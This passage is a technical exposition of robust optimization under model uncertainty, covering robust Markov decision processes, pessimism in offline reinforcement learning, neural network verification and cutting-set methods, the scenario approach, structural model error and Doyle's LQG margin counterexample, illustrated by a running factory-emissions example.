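A state-wise set keeps the links between actions in the same state but lets probabilities vary independently across states. Suppose two actions in one state fail with probabilities $t$ and $0.4 - t$, with $t$ again between 0.1 and 0.3. If each action has its own set, both may fail 30% of the time, so the guaranteed chance of success is 0.7. With a state-wise set, the planner can choose between the actions by tossing a fair coin, which makes the overall failure probability 0.2 for every $t$ and raises the guaranteed chance of success to 0.8.

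An optimal policy may therefore have to be random. Grand-Clément notes that this can be hard to explain to practitioners, for instance when the actions are medical treatments. The action the coin selects may still fail with probability 30%. A state-wise set makes no difference in the two-step example because the steps start from different states.

State-wise problems can still be solved in polynomial time if the set is convex, but each update must find the best mixture of actions against a joint worst case, instead of computing one minimum per action. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that even with rectangular sets, the updates can require too much computation for practical use.

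Shared factors link different states. Here the transition probabilities are

$$P(\cdot\mid s,a) = \sum_i u_{sa}(i)\, w^i,$$

where the weights $u_{sa}(i)$ are known, nonnegative and add up to 1. Each factor $w^i$ is an unknown distribution over next states with its own uncertainty set. One factor might describe what happens on hot days and another what happens on cool days.

*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that the dynamic programming equation still holds for these sets. Grand-Clément shows that this requires rewards that do not depend on the next state. The worst $w^i$ is then the one with the lowest expected $V(s')$. It is the same for every state and action, so the separate minimizations never conflict.

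For the same reason, the worst case with shared factors is the same as if every state and action had its own independent copy of them. The benefit of sharing is statistical, since the planner can pool data from all the states that share a factor and may be able to justify smaller sets. Shared factors also can't represent the offsetting errors of the two-step example. Because the weights are never negative, raising a factor's failure probability can't make one step more likely to fail and another less likely.

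If rewards may depend on the next state, even a single shared factor makes the worst case of a fixed policy NP-hard to compute, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Grand-Clément, who credits ChatGPT with finding the proof, reduces a well-known network problem to this one. The states represent people, and each next state is a new draw from one unknown distribution. The reward is 0 if the last two people drawn know each other, and 1 otherwise, including when the same person is drawn twice. The expected reward is lowest when the draws are spread evenly over the largest group whose members all know each other. If that group has $k$ members, the expected reward per step is $1/k$, the chance of drawing the same person twice in a row. Anyone who could compute the worst case could therefore find the size of the largest such group, which is NP-hard.

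Evaluating a fixed policy is also NP-hard for general convex sets. Grand-Clément argues that rectangularity is, in a certain sense, the weakest assumption that preserves dynamic programming. If only a few numbers are unknown, a planner can still check a finished policy by calculating its value for many settings of those numbers, as with $t$, but finding the best policy this way is much harder.

Ambiguity sets do not avoid these limits. If the transition probabilities are random and change at every step, only their average affects the chance of reaching each next state. Grand-Clément shows that if their distributions can vary separately for each state and the possible averages form a closed convex set, the problem is equivalent to a robust one with those averages as its uncertainty set. If the probabilities are instead drawn once and then stay fixed, the problem is generally intractable, even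 with only two possible models and known odds.

### What robust policies cost in early tests

Iyengar tested robust dynamic programming on randomly generated problems with 100 or 200 states, in which the planner repeatedly decides whether to stop and collect a reward or accept a penalty and continue. He estimated the transition probabilities from a simulated history and put a relative-entropy uncertainty set around the estimate for each state. At a 95% confidence level, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy when the estimates were exactly right, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times the ordinary policy's. Iyengar suggests that the two policies differ in only a few critical states.

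(The printed formula for the ordinary policy's worst case lets it choose again at each step, which would make the ratio exactly 1. The reported ratios presumably come from keeping its choices fixed.)

The 2.5 assumes that the probabilities in every state are at their worst at once, so it overstates the practical benefit if that is unlikely. The 95% confidence level also applies to each state separately. With 100 states and independent errors, all the sets contain the true probabilities only about 0.6% of the time. The policy's predicted value can still be a valid lower bound when some sets miss the true probabilities, but the 95% level does not establish that it is.

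Robustness also added more computation than early claims suggested. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003) state in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that it adds practically none. In Iyengar's tests, the robust and ordinary methods needed about the same number of passes, but with 2,000 states the robust method took 650 seconds and the ordinary one took 136. Iyengar cautions that neither program was optimized.

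### Policies optimized inside a learned model

Robust dynamic programming needs a reasonably small uncertainty set for every state and action. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) object that this requires data from every failure state the policy is supposed to avoid.

The problem is most serious in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy from a fixed record of past behavior and can't collect more data before doing so. In the model-based version, it learns a transition model from the record and optimizes the policy inside that model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that the model's mistakes can build up from step to step in a simulated run, and that the optimizer may prefer an action only because the model overrates its results. This is the optimizer's curse with far more candidates,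 since ten possible actions at each of 20 steps give $10^{20}$ sequences. The policy also influences which states it reaches, so optimization can steer it toward states where the model's predictions are too optimistic.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a failure at any step ruins it. For each step, the record contains 1,000 trials of a familiar action that succeeds 99% of the time, and three trials each of ten unfamiliar actions that succeed half the time. An unfamiliar action has a 1 in 8 chance of succeeding in all three trials, so at about 74% of the steps, at least one of the ten has a perfect record. A policy that chooses the action with the highest observed success rate will pick an unfamiliar action at those steps. On average, the model predicts a 95% chance that this policy will complete the task, but the true chance is about 0.01%. Using the familiar action at every step would give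 an 82% chance.

Pessimistic methods reduce the predicted value of actions with little data. Three successes in three trials give a 95% lower confidence bound of $0.05^{1/3} = 0.37$ on the success probability. The familiar action, with 990 successes in 1,000 trials, has a bound of 0.983. A planner that compares these bounds always uses the familiar action and completes the task 82% of the time. Multiplying the bounds for each step gives a prediction of 71%. Even 71% is too high to guarantee for the whole task, because all the bounds would have to hold at once.

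The same caution can lower performance. Suppose one of the unfamiliar actions at each step never fails. A policy that used it would always complete the task, but the pessimistic planner still completes it only 82% of the time. An untested action like this would need about 175 successes in a row before the lower bound on its success rate exceeded 0.983.

### Penalties on uncertain predictions

Two methods from 2020 build pessimism into the learned model. MOPO subtracts a penalty $u(s,a)$ from the predicted reward wherever the model may be wrong. Wang and colleagues list it as a representative defense against errors in learned dynamics. MOReL ends a simulated run with a low reward when the run leaves the region that the data cover.

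A large enough penalty makes the model's prediction a lower bound. Let $\hat P$ be the learned model, $P$ the true one, and $V$ the value of a policy in the learned model with the penalized rewards. To keep the formula short, suppose that the reward depends only on the state and action. If the penalty for the policy's action $a$ in each state $s$ satisfies

$$u(s,a) \;\ge\; \gamma \sum_{s'} \big(\hat P(s'\mid s,a) - P(s'\mid s,a)\big) V(s'),$$

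then

$$V(s) = r(s,a) - u(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'\mid s,a) V(s') \;\le\; r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a) V(s').$$

Applying the same inequality to $V(s')$, and then to each later state, shows that $V(s)$ is at most the policy's true value. A sufficient penalty is $\gamma$ times the total variation distance between the two predictions times the range of $V$. The bound holds for whichever policy the optimizer selects, provided the penalty is large enough for that policy.

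The true model is unknown, so the penalty is an estimate too. A common choice is to train several models on the same data and use their disagreement as the penalty. If the models all make the same mistake, their predictions agree, and the penalty is close to zero where it is needed. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, predicts a clear path and takes it. Several models given the same incomplete information could all predict a clear path. As with the factory's understated emission uncertainties, optimization then favors the actions whose penalties are too small.

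Penalties can also be too large. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Gaskett tested a method Heger proposed in 1994, which scores an action by its worst possible outcome, so a one-in-a-million failure counts as much as a certain one. Gaskett's alternative assumes only that, at each future step, the agent will with some probability take the worst action instead of the best. Cohen and Hutter's own agent, which can also defer to a mentor, considers only its most probable world models, adding them until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold.

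All these methods require choosing how pessimistic to be, which is hard to do from a fixed record of data. Comparing policies with different settings requires either real trials, which may be unsafe, or an estimate of how each policy would perform. If that estimate comes from the learned model, it contains the same errors that the penalty is supposed to correct.

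## Solving robust problems when the model is a neural network or a simulator

The factory's robust constraints were easy to solve because emissions were linear in the uncertain rates, so a formula or a few inequalities could replace the search for the worst case. This isn't possible with most learned models, so the planner has to approximate the worst case, search for it, or check only a sample of cases.

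### Which robust counterparts are easy

Linear constraints have tractable robust counterparts for nearly every uncertainty set that planners use. Ben-Tal and colleagues cover polyhedra, ellipsoids, and sets defined by semidefinite constraints, which require a matrix that depends linearly on the variables to have no negative eigenvalues. For other kinds of constraints, tractability depends much more on the shape of the set.

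| Constraint | Uncertainty set | Robust counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Polyhedron | Linear program |
| Linear | Intersection of ellipsoids | Second-order cone program |
| Linear | Set defined by semidefinite constraints | Semidefinite program |
| Convex quadratic | One ellipsoid | Semidefinite program |
| Convex quadratic | Box or intersection of ellipsoids | NP-hard in general |
| Semidefinite | Convex hull of a short list of scenarios | Semidefinite program |
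| Semidefinite | Ellipsoid or box | NP-hard in general |

The difficulty comes from the inner maximum. For example, a convex quadratic constraint $\|Ax\|^2 \le c$ might limit the energy of a signal. For a fixed plan $x$, the left-hand side is convex in the uncertain matrix $A$, so it reaches its maximum over a box at a corner. If the constraint were linear, the planner could find the worst value of each error separately. Here the worst value of one error depends on the others, and a box with 30 errors has about a billion corners. If the uncertainty set is a single ellipsoid, the S-lemma turns the inner maximum into a semidefinite program.

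Problems with yes-or-no decisions can also become hard. Bertsimas and colleagues report that finding the route with the shortest worst-case travel time is NP-hard with only two traffic scenarios, although the problem is easy when the travel times are known. If a budget set describes the uncertainty in $n$ travel times, however, the robust route can be found by solving at most $n+1$ ordinary shortest-route problems.

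A robust constraint can take less computation than the requirement it replaces. In a portfolio problem with 10 assets and 300 months of returns, Bertsimas and colleagues sought a high expected return and a low probability of loss. Solving eight versions exactly took 5.2 hours, whereas 600 robust approximations took under ten minutes. The exact portfolios had a loss probability at most two or three percentage points lower. When the returns were randomly perturbed by up to 2%, one of the three robust methods always did better than the exact portfolios. This result comes from a single random trial, though they call it typical.

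### How conservative an approximation is

If the exact counterpart is too hard, the planner can replace it with stricter constraints that a solver can handle. Every plan that passes is then robust, but some robust plans fail. Ben-Tal and colleagues measure this loss by scaling up the errors. Let $X_\rho$ be the set of plans that satisfy the constraints for all errors up to $\rho$ times their stated size, and let $Y$ be the set of plans that the approximation accepts. The approximation's level of conservativeness is at most $\alpha$ if

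$$X_\alpha \subseteq Y \subseteq X_1.$$

A plan that fails the approximate test would therefore break a constraint for some error of at most $\alpha$ times the stated size.

For convex quadratic constraints under a box, they give a semidefinite program with a level of at most $\pi/2 \approx 1.57$, however many errors there are. For intersections of ellipsoids, the bound grows very slowly with the total rank of the matrices that define the ellipsoids, and stays below 6.1 even when that total is 15 million.

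The number $\pi/2$ already appears in a simpler problem. Suppose the planner wants the maximum of $\zeta^\top Q \zeta$, where every error $\zeta_j$ is 1 or −1 and $Q$ has no negative eigenvalues. The value depends only on the products $\zeta_i\zeta_j$. The approximation replaces each product with the entry $X_{ij}$ of a matrix $X$, and maximizes $\sum_{ij} Q_{ij}X_{ij}$ over all $X$ with ones on the diagonal and no negative eigenvalues. Its optimal value $R$ is at least the true maximum, because the products form such a matrix.

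The true maximum of $\zeta^\top Q\zeta$ lies between $\tfrac{2}{\pi}R$ and $R$. The lower bound comes from drawing normal random numbers with the optimal $X$ as their covariance matrix and using their signs as the errors $\zeta$. Two such signs have an expected product of $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin X_{ij}$. The matrix with entries $\arcsin X_{ij} - X_{ij}$ has no negative eigenvalues, so the expected value of $\zeta^\top Q\zeta$ is at least $\tfrac{2}{\pi}R$, and at least one choice of signs does as well as this average.

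A similar bound applies to a standard control problem, finding a feedback rule that keeps a system stable when every entry of its matrices may be slightly wrong. Ben-Tal and colleagues look for a rule and a single quadratic certificate of stability that work for all the possible matrices. This is NP-hard, but their approximation either finds such a pair or proves that no such pair exists when the errors are 1.57 times larger. This factor does not depend on the size of the system.

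They consider a small constant factor acceptable because planners usually know the size of the errors only roughly. If the factory guarded against errors of 0.314 instead of 0.2, its output would fall from 45.5 to 43.2. But because the factor applies to the errors rather than the objective, a problem may have no feasible plan when the errors are 57% larger. The approximation may then reject every plan even though one exists that is robust to the original errors.

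### Searching for violations and proving there are none

Suppose the factory replaces its emission rates with a neural network $h(x,u)$ that predicts emissions from the plan $x$ and conditions $u$, such as temperature and humidity. The robust constraint is $h(x,u) \le 100$ for all $u$ in $\mathcal U$. Many networks consist of units that compute a weighted sum $z$ of their inputs and output $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max\{z,0\}$. Such a network is linear wherever no unit's sum changes sign, but 300 units can have up to $2^{300}$ combinations of signs. The inner search for the worst $u$ is therefore non-convex, and a method that stops at a local maximum may miss the highest emissions.

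A heuristic search climbs from many starting points or tries many samples. If it finds conditions with predicted emissions of 105, anyone can confirm the violation by running the network once. If it finds none, a violation may still exist. If a sound upper bound on predicted emissions over $\mathcal U$ is at most 100, the network never predicts a violation in that set. A bound of 105 doesn't prove that there is a violation, because the bound may be loose.

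*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual contest that included both kinds of method. For each problem, a tool has to prove that a network has a given property or find an input that violates it. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. SobolBox, one of the seven tools, samples inputs, improves the best ones by local search, and reports "safe" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these reports as high-confidence but unsound. In the main track, the judges counted 55 of its answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with 7 for the other six tools combined.

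A second scoring, which also accepted counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to one millionth, produced many more disputes. It allowed this margin because, when an output is that close to a limit, rounding can make the same input break the limit on one computer but not on another. This moved 382 of SobolBox's "safe" answers from correct to incorrect, along with up to 19 answers from each of four other tools.

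Such close calls are rare in randomly chosen plans but common in optimized ones, because the worst case of a robust plan usually lies exactly on the limit. A planner can avoid them by setting the limit slightly below 100, with a margin larger than the rounding error.

### Bound propagation and the margin it adds

Bound propagation computes a range for each unit, starting with the inputs and moving through the network layer by layer. Its simplest form, interval arithmetic, keeps only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. This can be very loose. Consider

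$$\mathrm{relu}(u) - \mathrm{relu}(u), \qquad u \in [-1,1].$$

The true value is always 0. Interval arithmetic computes the range $[0,1]$ for each term without accounting for the dependence between them, so it returns $[-1,1]$.

Suppose the factory's network predicts emissions of $2x + 10\,(\mathrm{relu}(u)-\mathrm{relu}(u))$, where $x$ is total output. The relu terms cancel, so conditions have no effect on the prediction and output could be 50. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of $2x+10$, which limits output to 45. The 10 units of margin come from the verifier, since neither the data nor the model contains any uncertainty that requires them. A trained network would not contain this exact expression, but it may have many units whose effects partly cancel.

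Linear bound propagation is tighter because it keeps track of how each quantity depends on the input. For $u$ between −1 and 1, it uses

$$\alpha u \;\le\; \mathrm{relu}(u) \;\le\; \tfrac12(u+1),$$

where $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1. Subtracting the lower bound from the upper one gives at most $\tfrac12 + |\tfrac12-\alpha|$. With $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$ this is no better than interval arithmetic, but with $\alpha = \tfrac12$ the bound is $\tfrac12$, and the factory can produce 47.5. The contest's winner, α,β-CROWN, chooses such numbers by gradient ascent.

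Splitting the range of $u$ at 0 removes the remaining looseness in the bounds. If $u$ is between −1 and 0, both terms are 0, and if $u$ is between 0 and 1, both equal $u$. Linear bounds are exact on each half, so output can be 50 again. This method is called branch and bound. The verifier keeps splitting the problem until the bounds on every piece are tight enough to prove the property or a search finds a violation. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of the network's units.

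Loose bounds also affect which plan the optimizer picks. If two plans have the same true worst case but the verifier's bound is tighter for one, the optimizer will favor that one. The chosen plan is still safe according to the model, but the optimizer may have rejected a better plan only because it was harder to verify.

### Mixed-integer encoding

A mixed-integer program can represent a relu network exactly. Suppose bound propagation has shown that a unit's sum $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $h > 0$. The solver gets a variable $y$ for the unit's output and a variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

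$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le h\delta, \quad y \le z - l(1-\delta).$$

If $\delta = 1$, the second and fourth constraints force $y = z$. If $\delta = 0$, the first and third force $y = 0$. In both cases $y = \mathrm{relu}(z)$. For the difference of the two identical terms, all four combinations of the two $\delta$ values give 0, so the encoding returns the true value.

Units whose sum can't change sign need no $\delta$, so tighter bounds make the program smaller. Solving it may still take exponential time, and α,β-CROWN uses this encoding only for smaller networks. If the solver runs out of time, its current upper bound on the worst case is still sound, apart from rounding errors.

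A verifier is complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* notes that incomplete verifiers are typically still sound. It also finds that the best-performing verifiers each solve many problems that others do not, so a planner may benefit from running several on the same constraint.

### The cutting-set algorithm

A verifier checks a given plan, but the planner still needs a method for finding one. Blankenship and Falk published such a method, now known as a cutting-set algorithm, in 1976.

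1. Start with a short list of conditions, such as the nominal ones.
2. Find the best plan that satisfies the constraint for every item on the list (the outer step).
3. Find the member of the uncertainty set that is worst for this plan (the inner step).
4. If the plan satisfies the constraint even there, stop. Otherwise, add that member to the list and return to step 2.

In the factory's original linear model with a budget of $\Gamma = 1$, only one rate at a time may reach 2.2. With only the nominal rates on the list, the solver might put all 50 units in the first process. The worst case is then a first rate of 2.2, which gives emissions of 110. With that case added to the list, the best plan puts all 50 units in the second process, and the worst case becomes a second rate of 2.2. With both cases on the list, the best plan produces 23.81 units in each process. Its worst-case emissions are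 exactly 100, so the algorithm stops, having found the same plan as the duality formula.

The final plan is optimal because each outer problem includes only some of the robust constraints, so its best value is at least as good as that of any robust plan. If its solution is robust, no robust plan can be better.

The algorithm may need infinitely many rounds, but its plans approach robustness if the constraint function $g$ is continuous and both the plans and the uncertain data come from closed, bounded sets. Suppose some of the plans $x_k$ converge to $x^*$, and let $u_k$ be the worst case for $x_k$. All later plans satisfy the constraint at $u_k$, so $x^*$ does too. As $x_k$ approaches $x^*$, the difference between $g(x_k,u_k)$ and $g(x^*,u_k)$ shrinks to zero. The worst-case value of $x_k$ therefore approaches a number no higher than the limit $b$, so $x^*$ is robust. In practice the planner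 stops when the remaining violation is small, and can lower $b$ in advance by that amount.

This guarantee no longer holds if the inner step is only heuristic. Suppose both rates can reach 2.2 at once, but the search raises only one rate at a time. The algorithm then stops at the same plan as before, with a total output of 47.6, and reports that the plan is robust. But if both rates are 2.2, the factory emits 104.8. The outer step makes such failures more likely because each round removes plans whose violations the search can find, leaving those whose violations it misses.

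A planner can still use a fast heuristic to build the list and run a sound verifier on the final plan. If the verifier proves the plan safe, it does not matter how the planner found it. If the verifier returns a bound of 103 but no actual violation, there is nothing to add to the list, so the planner has to tighten the bound, for example by further splitting, or choose a more cautious plan.

The outer step may also be non-convex if the network's prediction depends on the plan in a complicated way. A solver that finds only a local optimum can still produce a safe plan, but we can no longer tell from that plan's value how much output must be given up for robustness.

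Savage, del Rio Chanona and Oluleye (2023), in *Robust Market Potential Assessment*, apply a cutting-set method to policies that encourage industry to adopt low-carbon technology. Technologies become cheaper as more firms use them, which makes the model nonlinear, and they keep this effect rather than simplify the model. They study carbon capture in European steelmaking and hydrogen boilers in the British chemical industry. With parallel computing, they solve the robust problems in times of the same order of magnitude as the nominal ones. They describe the policies as immune to the uncertain factors, but also call the solutions approximately robust. Immunity is guaranteed only if the method's inner step finds the true worst case of the nonlinear model.

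### What verifiers can handle

The networks in the 2025 contest ranged from about 100 parameters to about 138 million. The table gives the sizes of some of the problems, but the tools did not solve all of them.

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | What the tool has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | A controller stabilizes a drone with learned dynamics |
| cersyve | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | A safety certificate holds in every state |
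| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Advice to aircraft on a collision course is correct |
| ml4acopf | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Predicted power flows nearly satisfy grid limits |
| cifar100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small image changes do not alter the label |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | Small image changes do not alter the label |

The largest networks appear only with small uncertainty sets. Some VGGNet16 problems let a single pixel vary, and other image problems allow camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimeter. A robust plan usually needs protection over a much larger set. The cersyve problems come closer because they cover a system's entire bounded state space, but their networks have at most about 4,000 parameters and six inputs.

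In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 problems, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a violation in the other 1,082. It ran on a machine with one graphics processor, with time limits of 100 seconds per cifar100 problem and 116 seconds per ACAS Xu problem. In the original ACAS Xu study, some proofs took days and others never finished. A cutting-set algorithm calls the verifier in every round, so 50 rounds of 100 seconds would take 83 minutes. VNN-COMP scheduled its next contest for July 2026, so these figures may have improved.

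Kaulen and colleagues would eventually like to require a proof for every "safe" answer. Until then, users have to trust the verifier's code, whereas they can check a robust linear program's certificate with a few sums. One problem set tests verifiers on networks with deliberately hidden violations, so any "safe" answer probably indicates a bug.

LSNC-ReLU is the benchmark that most closely resembles robust planning with a learned world model. A small network approximates the motion of a quadrotor drone in two dimensions, and a second network controls the drone. The verifier must show that a measure of distance from the target state decreases at every state in a given region. These problems cover many possible states but only one model of the motion, so a proof applies to the network that approximates the drone's motion and not necessarily to the drone itself. LSNC-ReLU was not in the main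 track, so the totals above do not include it.

Most of these problems involve a single evaluation of a network. Control requires bounds over many steps, and looseness in those bounds can accumulate. Suppose the possible states form a square and each step rotates them by 45 degrees. The true set never grows, but the smallest upright square around the rotated one has sides 1.41 times as long. A verifier that replaces the set with this upright square at every step multiplies the sides by 1,024 in 20 steps. Sasaki (2026) reports on a separate competition for such closed-loop systems, in which four tools took part in 2026.

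*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes similar limits in methods that verify a policy while learning it. These methods need an accurate explicit model of everything relevant to safety, need known and differentiable dynamics, or do not scale to large domains. One of them, safe policy improvement, is a form of robust optimization. It keeps all world models consistent with the data and changes the policy only if the change is an improvement under all of them. According to Delgrange, this needs a lot of data and does not scale to general state spaces. The paper proposes a research agenda to overcome these limits and has no experiments.

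### The scenario approach

A planner who can run a simulator but not analyze it cannot propagate bounds through it. Without further assumptions, no number of runs can rule out a violation under untried conditions, but the planner can use runs to bound the probability of one. In the scenario approach, the planner draws $N$ independent scenarios $u^1,\dots,u^N$, finds the best plan that satisfies the constraint in all of them, and asks how often this plan will fail in new ones.

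Suppose the objective and the constraint are convex in the plan for every scenario, each problem has a feasible plan, and the solver always picks a unique optimum. With $d$ decision variables, at most $d$ scenarios then determine the plan, in the sense that removing any other one would not change it. If a new scenario breaks the constraint, adding it to the list would change the plan, so it would be one of the determining scenarios among $N+1$. Since each of the $N+1$ scenarios is equally likely to be the new one,

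$$\Pr(\text{violation in a new scenario}) \le \frac{d}{N+1}.$$

This probability is an average over all the samples the planner might have drawn. For a particular sample, let $V$ be the resulting plan's true probability of a violation. Campi and Garatti proved in 2008 that

$$\Pr(V > \varepsilon) \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

The right-hand side is the probability of fewer than $d$ heads in $N$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\varepsilon$. No better bound holds for all convex problems, because some reach it exactly.

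For the factory with its two processes, $d = 2$. If the planner accepts violations on 5% of days and wants to be 99% confident, the condition is

$$0.95^N + 0.05N \times 0.95^{N-1} \le 0.01,$$

and the smallest $N$ that meets it is 130. More confidence is cheap, since 326 scenarios reduce the chance of a bad sample to one in a million. Rarer violations are expensive. Limiting them to one day in a million with 99% confidence would take about 6.6 million scenarios.

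The scenario approach's bound depends on the number of decisions, not on the number of uncertain quantities. With ten processes, the factory would need 371 scenarios instead of 130. Conformal sets add more unnecessary protection as the number of uncertain quantities grows.

Non-convex problems have no such limit on the number of determining scenarios. A neural network controller with 300 weights might pass every scenario the planner used to choose it and still fail in many others. The planner can instead use a bound based on the number of possible plans. An unsafe plan, with a violation probability above $\varepsilon$, passes $N$ scenarios with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. With $M$ possible plans, the chance that any unsafe plan passes is at most $M(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For a million plans, 360 scenarios are enough for the same 5% limit and 99% confidence. If each of the 300 weights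 is a 32-bit number, the planner needs about 130,000 scenarios.

A tighter bound may be possible after solving the problem. If rerunning the solver on only $k$ of the scenarios gives the same plan, the other $N-k$ scenarios act as a test. Counting the ways to choose $k$ scenarios and dividing the accepted error probability $\beta$ equally among the possible values of $k$ gives

$$\varepsilon = 1 - \left(\frac{\beta}{N\binom{N}{k}}\right)^{1/(N-k)}.$$

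With 1,000 scenarios, $k = 10$ and 99% confidence, the violation probability is at most 6.4%. For a convex problem with ten decision variables, the bound is 1.9% with the same number of scenarios and confidence level.

Testing the plan on fresh scenarios is simpler and does not depend on convexity or on how the planner found the plan. If a fixed plan has no violations in 90 new scenarios, the planner can be 99% confident that it fails on at most 5% of days. A planner who revises the plan after a failure must draw new scenarios and divide the 1% chance of error among all the attempts.

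Like any chance constraint, these bounds don't limit the size of violations, and they hold only for the distribution that the scenarios came from. If the scenarios come from a simulator, the bound limits how often the plan fails in the simulator, and more runs can't correct an error in the simulator.

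## Wrong parameters and wrong models

A simulator can contain a wrong number or a wrong description of how things work, and robust optimization deals with wrong numbers much better. Suppose the factory's model sets total emissions to $ax$, where $x$ is total output and $a$ is 2. If the true rate is 2.2, the error is parametric, which means that some setting of the model's own parameters would remove it. Now suppose the rate really is 2, but a seal in the machinery leaks more as output rises, so that true emissions are

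$$2x + 0.004x^2.$$

This error is structural because no value of $a$ would remove it. The rate would have to be 2.04 to give the right emissions at an output of 10, but 2.2 at an output of 50.

At the nominal plan of 50 units, either error leads to emissions of 110. Their effects differ at other outputs, so data from those outputs can help distinguish them. Whether an error is parametric also depends on the model. If the modeler adds a term $cx^2$, the leak becomes a parametric error, which setting $c = 0.004$ corrects.

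### A rate fitted at low output

Suppose the factory has so far run only at low output, for 30 days at 5 units and 30 days at 15, and each day's measured emissions per unit have an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Because of the leak, true emissions per unit are 2.02 at 5 units and 2.06 at 15. A typical record averages 2.04, and the 95% interval for a constant rate is 2.04 ± 0.025. The robust plan, which assumes the rate at the top of this interval, produces 48.4 units and actually emits 106.2.

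With 6,000 days of the same kind of data, the interval shrinks to 2.04 ± 0.003, the robust plan rises to 49.0 units, and true emissions rise to 107.5. More data make the plan worse because the interval covers only uncertainty about the best constant rate, not the possibility that the rate isn't constant.

The linear model is nearly right within the range of the data. It understates emissions by 0.3 at 15 units but by 7.4 at 48.4 units. The robust plan lies far outside that range, where the missing term matters most.

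A planner who includes the term $cx^2$ can do much better with the same 60 days of data. The estimate of $c$ is typically 0.004 with a standard error of 0.0026, so an ordinary test would not reject the hypothesis that there is no leak. If the planner keeps the term anyway and uses the upper 95% limit for the rate at each output, the plan produces 42.8 of the 45.8 units the factory can legally produce, and emits 92.9. With the term included, the lack of data at high output widens the interval there, as it should.

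The earlier box of $2 \pm 0.2$ would also have been enough, but only by luck. Its plan of 45.5 units emits 99.2 with the leak. If the regulator doubled the limit to 200, the same box would allow 90.9 units, which would emit 215.

### Which sets can contain the leak

Not all sets of distributions can represent the leak. For simplicity, suppose the measurements are exact, so the record contains only the rates 2.02 and 2.06, equally often. At an output of 50, the leak makes the rate 2.2 every day.

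| Set built around the low-output record | Can it contain a rate of 2.2 every day? |
|---|---|
| Interval around 2.04 | Yes, if it extends at least 0.16 |
| All distributions with the record's mean and variance | No |
| Kullback–Leibler ball, usual order | No, whatever the radius |
| Kullback–Leibler ball, reversed order | No, but a radius of 2.3 allows it on 90% of days |
| Type-1 Wasserstein ball | Yes, with a radius of at least 0.16 |

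The moment set allows rare rates far above 2.2 but rules out even a modest shift in the average. Only the reversed Kullback–Leibler ball can add a rate missing from the record, and a radius of 2.3 is 23 times the radius used in the earlier examples.

Of the sets of distributions, the Wasserstein ball can most easily include the changed distribution, because it measures distance by the change in the rate, which is small. The planner still has to choose a radius of 0.16. Cross-validation on the low-output record would give no reason to choose a radius nearly that large, because the test days are all low-output days too.

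None of these sets adds a variable that the model lacks. Suppose the leak also contaminates a well. If the model describes only emission rates, no distribution of rates can represent the damage to the water, however large the ball.

Learned models can lack such variables by design. Wang and colleagues describe a family of models, including DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero, that predict only what planning for the task requires, such as rewards and values. Such a model may represent two situations identically because they lead to the same reward, even though they differ in a variable that determines which action is safe.

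When the missing mechanism affects a variable that the model does contain, the planner can cover it without knowing its form. Let emissions be $2x + h(x)$, where $h$ may be any function with $0 \le h(x) \le w(x)$. The robust constraint is $2x + w(x) \le 100$. With $w(x) = 0.006x^2$, the factory can produce 44.2 units, and the constraint holds whether leaks grow smoothly, start suddenly at some output, or follow any other pattern within the bound. In robust control, engineers similarly bound how strongly the dynamics left out of a model can respond to their input, and require stability for every system within that bound. It is hard to justify $w$ at outputs where nobody has taken measurements.

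### Optimal controllers without margins

A controller optimized for one kind of uncertainty can lack any guaranteed protection against another. In control theory, a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator controls a linear system subject to random disturbances. It estimates the system's state from noisy measurements and minimizes the expected sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. If the controller could observe the full state exactly, it would keep the system stable even if its actions had only half the assumed strength. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that when the controller has to estimate the state, no margin for such errors is guaranteed, however small.

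Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two state variables. Let $m$ be the true strength of the control action divided by its assumed strength, so $m = 1$ if the model is right. The controlled system can be stable only if

$$1 - \frac{d+f-4}{2df} \;<\; m \;<\; 1 + \frac{1}{df}, \qquad d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}, \quad f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the intensity of the disturbances and $q$ is the weight on deviations relative to control effort. When both are 60, $d = f = 10$, and the system becomes unstable if the action is 1% too strong or 8% too weak. Increasing $q$ and $\sigma$ can make the permitted range arbitrarily narrow.

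Assuming larger disturbances, as a cautious engineer might, makes the design in this example less robust. Raising $\sigma$ from 60 to 9,600 reduces the permitted excess strength from 1% to 0.1%. Designing for large disturbances does not protect against a wrong $m$, because disturbances push the system around, whereas an error in $m$ changes how the system responds to the controller. Doyle thought it might help to design the estimator with fictitious disturbances chosen to imitate the error of concern. The result shows that the designer has to check each LQG regulator, not that all of them are fragile.

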